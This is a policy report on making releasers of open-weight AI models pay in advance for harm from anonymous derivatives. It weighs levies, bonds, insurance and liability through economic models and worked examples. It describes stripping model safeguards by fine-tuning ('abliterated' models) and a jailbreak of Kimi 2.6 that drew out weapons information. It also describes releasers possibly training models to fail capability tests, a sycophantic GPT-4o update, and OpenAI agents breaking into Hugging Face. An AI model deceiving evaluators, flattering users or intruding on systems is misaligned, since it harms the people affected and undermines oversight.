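# Charging the releasers of open-weight AI models for the risk of later derivatives

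## What open weights and derivatives are, and who pays for harm now

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model with standard software. The releaser is the person or organisation that first publishes the weights. Other people can then modify the model, often anonymously, and share the result, which is called a derivative. Some derivatives may cause harm, and the people harmed may find nobody who can compensate them.

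A government could ask the releaser to pay for that risk in advance. It might charge a levy on release, hold a bond that it returns if nothing goes wrong, require insurance, or adapt the rules that make manufacturers pay for the disposal of packaging and old electronics. Few published proposals apply any of these to open-weight models, so many of the arguments for and against them come from general economics and law.

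### From a release to an anonymous copy

Developers who publish weights usually don't release the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for its September 2026 report on open AI, and none came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The missing parts hardly matter to anyone who wants to modify a model, because the weights are enough.

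The most common kind of modification is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small amount of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often without further training. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's answers. The new model can gain much of the other's ability without containing any of its weights. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative, and it can have more than one parent. For example, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes distilled models that carry both an MIT licence and the base model's licence.

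Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosts more than three million of them, and developers have built over 170,000 derivatives on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Both figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Nearly all derivatives are made for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a language, a trade or a cheaper computer.

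OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse dangerous requests and published its weights on Hugging Face in August 2025. Suppose a skilled hobbyist downloads the weights, fine-tunes the refusals away and uploads the result under a new name from a throwaway account. A second person merges that copy with a model that is good at programming. A third, who could not have done either step, downloads the merged model to a private machine and uses it to attack a hospital's network. OpenAI knows none of these people. If the hospital even learns that a model was involved, it can trace the attack only to a file with an unfamiliar name and two anonymous authors.

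That sequence is invented, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour. One capable team strips the safeguards (the training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and re-releases the model, and ordinary users then only have to run it. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the community's word for models that no longer refuse, returns more than 8,000 entries, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That count shows how easy such models are to find, but not how capable they are or how many people use them for harm. The evidence of harm is firmer for images. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems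 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Some misuse involves no derivative. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week manipulating the instructions given to Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, until it produced weapons information. This kind of manipulation doesn't change the weights, and it works on closed models too. Policymakers designing a charge for the risk of derivatives would have to exclude such cases or explain why they included them.

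### What the releaser gives up

A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could do so because every user reached the model through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI took down its own page.

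The releaser also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and usually learns of misuse from the news or from researchers. A closed developer, by contrast, can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and shut accounts. If the releaser finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it, and someone who wants to keep the flaw has good reason not to. Filters that run alongside the model do not help much, since whoever holds the weights can switch them off. According to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the French developer Mistral warned that the protections on its own servers do not come with the weights of its Large 4 model, and that anyone hosting the model must supply their own. Mistral also says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on three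 public tests, but that figure describes the model as published and does not show how a modified copy will behave.

Safeguards built into a model's weights are easy to remove. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that users can alter a model's behaviour "with minimal cost and effort", after a training process that took very large resources. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make removal difficult. Tests have to establish how difficult it can become, and the result bears directly on whether anyone can put a price on the risk.

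The largest models are harder to run, which gives some protection against misuse. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors even in its default compressed version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open weights lies mainly with well-resourced actors. I would not rely on this protection for long, though, because capable open models increasingly run on modest hardware, and distillation is designed to transfer ability from large models to small ones.

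### Why a tax on training compute does not reach derivatives

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The standard remedy for a harmful externality, which goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, is a corrective charge equal to the activity's expected harm to others. Suppose a release is worth €8 million to the releaser and carries an expected harm to strangers of €12 million. Without a charge, the releaser publishes, and society as a whole is €4 million worse off. With a €12 million charge, it does not publish unless it can make the release safer. If spending €3 million on better safeguards would cut the expected harm to €2 million, the charge would fall to €2 million as well. The releaser would then pay €5 million in all and still gain €3 million by publishing.

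The figures leave out benefits to outsiders, which are also externalities. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work, CBS News reports. The releasers of those models had no particular claim to a share of that benefit. If outsiders in the example gained €20 million from the release, a charge for the harm alone could prevent a release that was worthwhile overall.

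A tax on training compute would fall on the original training run, while the dangerous step in the story above is the hobbyist's fine-tuning. Compute otherwise seems convenient to charge for, because developers can count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and regulators already use it. According to Chae and colleagues, the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models applies from 10²⁶.

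Some arithmetic shows how wide the gap is. Take an invented tax of €1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A training run at the EU threshold then owes €10 million. Now let someone fine-tune a model of Ergo's size on ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is on the order of a hundred books. About 55 billion of Ergo's parameters are active for each token, and a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

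6 × (55 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tuner owes about €3.30 in tax, and the tax office may not be able to find him. Raising the rate does not solve the problem, because a rate high enough to tax that one act of fine-tuning at €1 million would tax the original training run at about €3 trillion.

Two companies that train identical models also pay the same tax, even if one keeps its model on its own servers, where it can monitor and correct it, and the other releases the weights. The tax therefore doesn't discourage release, which is the decision that creates the hazard. The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps changing. Amazon estimates that Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2 Base, an older Moonshot model, on code that was in neither model's training data, Mint reports. If that in-house figure is roughly right, a fixed tax per FLOP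 would raise about a twentieth as much for the same coding skill.

A compute tax might still reduce the risk from derivatives indirectly, by making capable models more expensive to train and therefore rarer. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, which gives some reason to worry about large training runs. But the tax is a poor way to price the risk from derivatives, because it charges developers for training a model rather than for releasing its weights.

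### Who releases open weights, and on what terms

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come mainly from China. Mozilla's assessment, as reported by Tech.eu, places Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders. Hugging Face says the best open models trail closed ones by two to five months on some benchmarks. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in the autumn. Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model built in-house. It scores 38 on an independent index, compared with 47 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models.

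Open-weight licences differ mostly in what they require of the user. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* and menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* describe the two newest. Chae and colleagues' study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 covers the older families.

| Releaser and model | Licence | Conditions on the user | Source |
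|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Ergo | Amazon's own | May modify and sell; must follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy | Business Today |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Modified MIT | May modify and sell; needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model as a service | menow.fr |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A usage policy exists, but the models' documentation does not refer to it | Chae and colleagues |
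| Meta, Llama | Meta's own | Acceptable-use policy forms part of the licence | Chae and colleagues |

Among the 500 models, 61.4% carry permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, and only 21.2% come with an acceptable-use policy. Apache 2.0 and MIT both provide the work "as is", without warranty, and broadly disclaim the author's liability for damage from its use. These disclaimers operate between the releaser and anyone who accepts the licence. The hospital in the example did not agree to the licence, so the disclaimer alone does not decide whether the hospital can sue.

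Use policies put the duty on the user, and Chae and colleagues doubt that releasers can enforce them. A user may never have seen or accepted the policy. If the releaser attaches the policy to a standard open-source licence, the licence's broad grant of rights may override it. The releaser also has no practical way to detect a breach. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it. Even a perfectly enforced policy would only give the releaser a claim against the user, without setting aside any money for a victim.

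### Payment before harm and liability after it

Releasers pay for some precautions before publication, but none of that money goes to people whom a derivative later harms. The EU's Code of Practice calls for releasers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until selected security partners had examined the model.

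Tse and colleagues describe these duties and a range of voluntary measures, but mention no levy, bond or compulsory insurance. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so it partly reflects a releaser's view of what releasers should do. The omission suggests that releasers in late 2026 pay nothing in advance for harm done by derivatives, but the framework covers risk management, not tax or insurance law, and some narrow national requirement could exist. Under the EU's code, a person who changes a model significantly counts as its new provider, yet Tse and colleagues call it "not yet settled" who is liable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends. Until a court or legislature decides, victims bear the loss unless they can find somebody to sue.

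An upfront charge and liability after the event can cost the releaser the same on average but work very differently. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of leading to €500 million of harm. With an upfront charge, the releaser pays €5 million on the day of publication, whether or not any harm follows. Under liability, the releaser pays nothing unless the harm occurs, and then owes €500 million. The victim can collect that only if they can trace the derivative back to its source, the law holds the releaser responsible, and the releaser still has the money. An upfront charge avoids these conditions, but someone has to estimate the probability and size of the harm before the derivative exists. Bonds and insurance combine the two approaches, since the releaser puts up money or buys cover before publication and later events determine who receives a payment.

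## Why charge the releaser and not the person who did the fine-tuning

In the hospital example, OpenAI attacked nobody, and strangers did both the modifying and the damage. Anyone who wants to send OpenAI the bill needs a reason, and the economics of accident law supplies most of one. The argument has five premises:

1. Publishing a model's weights creates expected harm to people who had no part in the release.
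2. Victims often cannot find the person who modified the model, or that person cannot pay them.
3. The releaser can reduce the risk.
4. The releaser will reduce the risk if it bears the cost.
5. The releaser has to pay in advance, because it may also be unable to pay afterwards.

The last premise is needed to justify a levy, a bond or insurance. Without it, the other premises support only ordinary liability after harm has occurred.

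### Whether release adds to the harm

The evidence of past harm is thin. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call verifiable cases of concrete harm by people who modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused the harm, and partly because journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether somebody had modified its model. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is the clearest exception. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that makes mass-casualty harm much easier, though he thinks one is only a matter of time.

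A harmful derivative adds nothing to total harm if its user would have done the same damage with another model. The relevant risk is therefore marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools.

However, a short clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. An event with an annual probability of 0.0002 has a 99.8% chance of not occurring in a given decade, so ten quiet years barely distinguish that probability from zero. The record therefore doesn't refute the premise that the risk is real, but it can't be used to set the price either.

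The evidence is firmer that modifying a model can make it more capable as well as weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite Davidson and others, who studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A releaser that tests only the model it publishes may therefore underestimate what a derivative can do.

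Outsiders gain from releases too, which is one reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence law to strict liability for AI developers. On balance, the premise is plausible for the most capable models but weak for the many ordinary ones, which add almost nothing to what an attacker can already download.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

If the hospital could find the attacker and the hobbyist, and they could pay for the damage, there would be little reason to involve OpenAI. Economists call a wrongdoer judgment-proof when he cannot pay the damages he owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) contains the standard model of the consequences.

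In a simple version, a person or firm with wealth W might cause harm H. Care at level x costs c(x) and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Society is best off when the party minimises c(x) + p(x) × H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a court cannot collect more than W, so a party that looks only at its own expected costs minimises

c(x) + p(x) × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly as he would treat a $30,000 one. He takes too little care, and he also goes ahead with risky activities that are not worth their full cost to society. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable party with very little wealth takes no care at all.

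Anonymity weakens the incentive further. If victims find the wrongdoer only with probability q, his expected penalty after an accident falls to q × min(H, W). A hobbyist with $50,000 and a 2% chance of being traced stands to lose $1,000 on average if his derivative causes $10 million of harm.

Contrary to earlier work, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that insolvency and escape from a lawsuit affect precaution differently. The formula suggests that a person who cannot pay has no reason to stop the harm from growing beyond his wealth, while a rich person who usually escapes still bears a small share of every extra dollar of harm. The hobbyist who fine-tunes a model is both unable to pay and likely to escape. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to lose, but the police must be able to find them.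 Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, describes similar obstacles in ordinary open-source software, where contributions are free, anonymous and scattered among many people.

### Regulating the people who modify models

Many of those who modify models are neither anonymous nor poor. They include university researchers, start-ups and multinational companies, and a government could regulate them directly. Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme that would apply only to people who modify a model that is already regulated. It would cover those who knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards, and those who have some other reason to think they may have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, for example because the original developer warned against the change or because they used a great deal of compute. They would have to register with a regulator and show either that the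 modified model stays within acceptable limits or that they have contained the danger.

Regulating the fine-tuner directly has advantages over charging the releaser. The regulator can act against the person who created the danger, who may also understand it best. A company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers knows that it has done so, while the releaser does not. Direct regulation also stops a developer from setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company from doing.

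Direct regulation would cover a large and varied group of small developers. Some would give up, and others would ignore the law. Williams and colleagues do not recommend direct regulation yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, and watch for harm from modified models before going further.

Their test would cover the hobbyist, since he removed the safeguards on purpose, but he would not register. Direct regulation works on people who can be identified and found and who have something to lose, and victims can usually sue those people anyway. A charge on the releaser, if it is needed at all, is needed for harm done by everyone else, so a sensible charge would exclude harm done by companies that can be held liable for their own derivatives.

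### Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall

Economists have studied a closely related problem in the markets for guns and cars. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, find that a manufacturer should pay nothing for harm its customers do to other people if those customers can pay in full. Customers who expect to pay for accidents use the product carefully, look for safe designs and buy no more than is worthwhile.

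Customers who cannot pay for the harm they cause are careless, and they prefer cheap, dangerous designs. For them, Hay and Spier favour a rule under which the customer pays as much of the damages as he can and the manufacturer pays the rest. The customer is still too careless, because he risks only what he owns. But the manufacturer now gains from a safer design, and the product's price rises to include the harm it will do on average. They add that similar results hold for customers who have plenty of money but will probably never have to answer for the damage. Someone with a good salary who modifies a model anonymously is in the same position.

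The result depends on customers being fairly alike. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99. The remaining one values it at $310.01, causes $300 of harm and cannot pay for that harm. If only customers are liable, competition sets the price at $10 and everyone buys. Society gains about $296 per 100 buyers after subtracting the harm. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, it has to add $3 to the price to cover the average harm, and at $13 the harmless buyers leave. The price must then rise to $310, only the harmful buyer remains, and the gain to society falls to one cent.

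Open-weight models have a similar mix of users, and a determined attacker will probably put up with more cost and trouble than a student will. But a levy has to affect these users differently, because the download is free and the releaser cannot pass the levy on through the price. Harmless users are affected only if the releaser decides not to publish, and then neither they nor the attacker get the model.

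In Hay and Spier's market, a charge can do some good even if the manufacturer cannot improve the product, because the charge raises the price and so reduces sales. When weights are free, a charge can work only by changing the model or by delaying or preventing its release. The argument for charging releasers therefore depends heavily on what they can do before release.

### What the releaser controls

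On dri.es, Drupal's founder argues that people should answer for the choices they control. A model's developer controls training, testing and release. A company that builds a product on the model controls what data and tools the product can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The user controls whether to misuse it deliberately. Anyone can use Drupal's code to run a fraudulent website, and he holds the site's owner responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project answers for how it handles security flaws in the code.

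Under this principle, the attacker and the hobbyist are the first to bear responsibility in the hospital case, but OpenAI still bears some because it controlled the release. The founder himself accepts that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. The checks he would require of product builders do not help against an attacker who builds his own tools. When someone misuses a private copy, the releaser may be the only party a regulator can find.

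A charge also doesn't require control over how people use the product. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers with employers, who can supervise and dismiss careless workers. A manufacturer typically has no such power after the sale, and the case for making it pay rests partly on its control over the design. Shavell is stricter, and expects extending liability to a third party to reduce risk only to the extent that the third party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. On either view, the releaser must be able to take some precaution that still works after publication.

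Williams and colleagues concede that many of the duties they list for original developers would be impractical for open models. A releaser can still remove dangerous material from the training data, test a copy it has deliberately made more dangerous, publish a smaller model or wait until defenders have had time to prepare. If built-in safeguards often fail after fine-tuning, the releaser controls the risk mostly by deciding whether to publish, and a charge is mainly a way to discourage the release of the most dangerous models.

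### Another person's crime

American courts have traditionally refused to make a manufacturer pay when a customer uses a working product to hurt someone on purpose. The exceptions that Hay and Spier describe involve malfunctions. For example, a pedestrian may recover damages from a carmaker if the brakes failed through no fault of the driver. When Hay and Spier wrote in 2005, lawsuits against gun makers over shootings had generally failed. Later that year, Congress gave gun makers broad immunity from suits over criminal misuse, with some exceptions.

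These cases rest on the doctrine of intervening cause. Another person's deliberate crime usually breaks the legal link between an earlier careless act and the harm. The main exception covers crimes that the careless person should have foreseen, especially where the danger of such a crime made the act careless. Legislatures can also restore the link. In many American states, as dri.es mentions, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

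A releaser would rely on the usual rule, and a victim would rely on the exception, because releasers know that people strip the safeguards from popular models. But the comparison with the bar favours the releaser, because a bartender can see that a particular customer is drunk, while a releaser knows only that some of its many users will misuse the model, which is closer to a gun maker's position.

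Some proposals for AI liability keep a version of the usual rule. One is Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design and describes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). The bill would make a model's developer pay for an AI system's wrongful conduct only if neither the user nor anyone who fine-tuned the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Under the bill, the hospital would have no claim against OpenAI, because the attacker intended the attack.

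Under Weil's broader proposal, a victim could potentially sue every company involved if one trained a model, a second fine-tuned it and a third deployed it, he told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In most American states, he said, the victim could collect the whole sum from any company that was liable. That company could then claim shares from the others. In the hospital case, OpenAI would be claiming a share from two anonymous accounts.

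A legislature can impose a levy without proving that a release caused any particular crime, because the doctrine of intervening cause governs lawsuits, not levies. The levy may still be unfair, since a law-abiding releaser would pay for choices that criminals make freely. Supporters can reply that the charge is not a punishment and only makes the releaser take into account the predictable harm from its decision. That reply is more persuasive when the releaser is a company that expects to profit than when it is a university that does not.

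Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, does not accept giving the weights away as a defence, though the university might also raise it. He traces the idea that open source deserves special protection to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that charities should not be liable for harm they cause. His earlier article compares donated code with donated food and blood. As Choi reads the common law, a donor's charitable purpose does not affect liability for tainted food. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

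Choi concludes that people who give code or models away owe ordinary care. That rebuts the claim that a free release should be exempt, but it is far from enough to justify an upfront charge. Under negligence law, a releaser that takes due care owes nothing for the harm that remains, whereas an upfront charge would make it pay for that harm too.

### Whether the releaser would respond

A charge that stays the same whatever the releaser does will not make a model safer. If the charge is $5 million for every large release, a developer that spends another $3 million on safety pays $8 million in total. Hay and Spier similarly argue that taxes on dangerous products can correct the number sold but give manufacturers too little reason to improve the design. The charge has to fall when the risk falls, so someone has to measure the risk.

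A levy based on a developer's own tests would discourage the developer from investigating and disclosing the dangers of its models, because each alarming result would increase the charge. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to have the same effect. Independent testers would help, and Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. But outsiders would still depend on the developer for access and information before release.

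Liability avoids some of this because the developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail, without having to convince anyone that they work. Weil argues that liability gives companies a reason to keep improving safety throughout a system's life, while approval before release gives them little reason to do so afterwards. This advantage is much smaller for open weights, because almost all of the releaser's useful precautions come before publication under either system.

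### Why payment might have to come first

The judgment-proof problem applies to releasers as well as to hobbyists. Take an invented firm that is worth $1 billion and publishes a model with a 0.0002 chance each year of leading to $100 billion of harm. Assume that a court would hold the firm fully liable. A safeguard that halves the probability has these values:

| | Expected annual cost before | Expected annual cost after | Value of the safeguard |
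|---|---|---|---|
| To society (H = $100 billion) | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| To the firm (W = $1 billion) | $0.2 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, society should want it, but the firm will reject it. A levy equal to the expected harm would cost the firm $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so the firm would adopt it. The firm can afford either levy, although it could never pay $100 billion.

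Shavell gives a related example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule that every operator must own $2 million would exclude some who could pay for the expected harm. Shavell (2005) warns again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can undesirably keep people with few assets out of activities. The same objection applies to any scheme that makes a releaser set aside enough money for the worst case.

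Negligence law would probably not solve the problem without an upfront charge. Shavell (1986) finds that insolvency weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful party escapes liability altogether. In the example, the firm would save $0.2 million a year by adopting the safeguard, since it would no longer owe anything after a disaster. That is twice its saving under strict liability but still only a fiftieth of what the safeguard is worth to society. Shavell's ranking also assumes that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money, as most of an AI company's precautions do.

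A levy fixes the incentive but doesn't ensure that victims are paid. A fund that collected $20 million a year from this firm would need 5,000 years to reach $100 billion. Pooling payments from many releasers would help, but a government would probably still have to pay for much of the damage from a disaster that large.

The need for advance payment also varies greatly between releasers. Amazon could pay for most of the harms that a court might plausibly attribute to it, so ordinary liability would give it a fairly good incentive to be careful. Liability also has the practical advantage, which Weil stresses, that nobody has to agree beforehand on how dangerous a model is, whereas an upfront charge requires that agreement.

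But Weil also recognises where liability fails. He told Filan that insurance policies currently tend to top out at around $10 billion. For larger harms, he proposes punitive damages after near misses, so that a company pays for disasters it risked even if they did not happen. He concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that this will not work for disasters that come without warning. Derivatives make the problem worse, because a near miss on a stranger's private machine may never be discovered.

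Weil also warns that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that courts may struggle to enforce judgments against a company with few assets in the country where the harm occurs. A levy has the same weakness. A European tax office cannot easily collect from a Chinese lab that publishes weights online and owns nothing in Europe, and Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Advance payment improves incentives most when the government can collect from the releaser and the model could do far more harm than the releaser could pay for.

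### A textbook, a gun, a security tool and a model

The five premises also apply to a chemistry textbook. A few readers will misuse it, and a poisoner may have no money. The author could leave out some chapters, would do so if the charge were high enough, and could not pay for a mass poisoning. Textbook authors plainly should not have to pay for poisonings, so the case for charging releasers must also depend on the sizes of the quantities involved.

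The table compares the textbook with a gun, an open-weight model and a security-testing tool such as Metasploit, a free program that packages known attacks so people can test their own systems. The entries are rough judgements.

| Product | What it adds for a wrongdoer | Control over who gets it | What the maker could change | Harm from one misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry textbook | Little, since other books contain the same facts | Almost none | Could omit material, at a cost to every student | Depends mostly on the reader's skill and materials |
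| Gun | A lot | Dealers can check each buyer | Locks, less lethal designs | Usually limited to people nearby |
| Security-testing tool | Saves time for someone with some skill | None if it is free | Could delay or omit the most dangerous attacks | Potentially large, but falls as owners fix the flaws |
| Open-weight model | From almost nothing to expert help, depending on the model | None after release | Training data, size, timing; safeguards are uncertain | Unknown, and possibly more than the releaser is worth |

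The correct charge for a chemistry textbook is close to zero. The book adds little to a reader's ability to make a poison, because the reader still has to understand the chemistry, obtain the materials and do the work, and the available precaution would damage the book's main use. The correct charge is also close to zero for a model that only repeats what a library contains.

A gun is in some ways easier to charge for than a model. The manufacturer sells each gun separately, so the price can include the expected harm, and a serial number helps the police trace it. The harm from one gun is also usually small compared with the manufacturer's wealth, so the manufacturer can pay afterwards if the law requires it, and there is less reason to collect in advance. A higher price would still have the drawback of driving away harmless owners, as in Hay and Spier's example.

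The closest comparison is the security tool, which anyone can copy and modify and which both defenders and attackers use. It mostly exploits known flaws, so it becomes less dangerous as people fix their systems, and its user still needs some skill. A model may be able to find new flaws and exploit them for someone who could do neither. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That model is closed, but the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months on some benchmarks.

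If an open-weight model helps an attacker no more than Metasploit does, there is no good reason to charge its releaser and exempt Metasploit's. There is a case for a charge only when a model supplies skills that attackers lack and its misuse could cause more damage than the people misusing it could pay for. The releaser must also have had some way to make the model safer or a good reason to withhold it. A small translation model would not meet these conditions, whether or not its weights are open.

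## A levy paid on release

For a model that does meet those conditions, the simplest upfront charge is a release levy, a nonrefundable payment that the releaser makes on publication. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a levy on releasing open weights, and the existing proposals concern AI in general. Bloomberg Law's *We Need a ChatGPT Tax to Compensate Society for AI's Blunders* (2023) calls for a tax on generative AI to fund projects that benefit the public. On the podcast Tax Notes Talk, Sarah Polcz argued that taxes suit society-wide harms better than lawsuits do, because a lawsuit needs a specific victim and wrongdoer. Her point applies well to anonymous derivatives, but neither proposal includes a method of charging for them. The design below is therefore this report's own, based on general economics and taxes on other products.

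### The formula and a $25 million example

The levy should equal the harm that the release will add, on average, over a fixed period:

levy = annual probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the risk due to this release × number of years

Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance each year that somebody uses a modified open model of a certain ability to cause a $100 billion loss. Half of that risk would exist without this release, because attackers could use other models. The levy covers five years. All of these inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic:

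0.0001 × $100 billion × 0.5 × 5 = $25 million

Discounting future harm at 3% a year would reduce the figure to about $23 million. The levy is proportional to every input, so a probability estimate ten times too high produces a levy of $250 million, and nobody yet knows how accurate such estimates can be.

Published weights never expire, but the levy covers only five years because better open models usually overtake an old one within a few years, after which an attacker gains little from using the old one. If the release accounts for half of the risk in its first year and that share halves every year afterwards, the levy falls to about $9.7 million. A constant share over five years is simpler but overcharges releasers when open models improve quickly.

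A complete levy would be the sum of calculations like this one for each kind of harm. Synthetic child abuse imagery, for example, would have a much higher probability and a much smaller loss per case than a $100 billion attack.

### What the levy could depend on

A tax office can't observe expected harm, so the law has to tie the levy to something officials can measure. The table compares four possibilities.

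| Basis of the levy | What it rewards | How a releaser could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per release | Publishing fewer models | Bundle several models together, or call a new model an update |
| Capability tier | Publishing a weaker model | Hide abilities during testing, or publish parts that users combine |
| Tested tamper resistance | Safeguards that are hard to remove | Build safeguards that defeat only the known tests |
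| Downloads or hosted use | Limiting distribution | Let other sites and file-sharing networks distribute the model |

A flat fee is the easiest to administer, but $25 million for every release would end the sharing of small, harmless models. The law would have to exempt them, which would require a threshold for danger and turn the flat fee into a crude system of capability tiers.

Under a tiered levy, testers would rate a model on dangerous tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. If a releaser owes $5 million in one tier and $25 million in the next, it saves $20 million by scoring just below the line. It might lower its score by removing dangerous material from the training data, which is what the government wants, or by training the model to fail the tests. Testers would also have to rate the model after fine-tuning, because cheap modifications can raise its abilities.

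A discount for tamper resistance rewards a precaution aimed at derivatives. If independent testers found that better safeguards cut the expected harm by 40%, the levy would fall from $25 million to $15 million. However, only one person has to remove the safeguards and share the result for others to use it. If 1,000 people try independently and each has a 1% chance of success, somebody will almost certainly succeed. If stronger safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%. A tenfold improvement in the test result would therefore justify a discount of only about a third.

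Downloads are a poor measure of risk because an attacker needs only one copy, and a rival could run up the releaser's bill with automated downloads. At three million downloads a month, roughly the rate for gpt-oss-120b, a $25 million levy spread over five years comes to about 14 cents per download. Hosted use is easier to count, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse, so a charge on hosted use falls on some of the least dangerous use.

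The most sensible combination is a capability tier with a discount for tamper resistance. If the tests are good enough, it would exempt most models and give the releasers of dangerous ones a reason to make them more tamper-resistant.

### Taxes compared with testing and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare taxes with direct regulation when nobody knows how much harm an algorithm will do. In the model, a single developer can sell the algorithm to everyone at once, or first test it on a limited number of users to learn about the harm. After the trial, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. The developer expects less harm than society does.

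If the developer and society agreed about the risk, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would lead the developer to decide correctly. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay too little. Suppose society expects a release to cause $25 million of harm, the developer expects $2 million, and the release is worth $10 million to the developer. The developer would publish under a tax on actual harm, but not if it had to pay a $25 million levy upfront, whatever it believed about the risk. This argument for upfront charges applies even to a company rich enough to pay for any disaster.

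But Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a tax on expected harm also has a problem. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance that a trial will lead to a profitable release, so it runs the trial on too many people. The tax can correct this only if the government knows what the developer believes. The developer has a reason to understate its optimism, because the correct tax is lower for a less optimistic developer.

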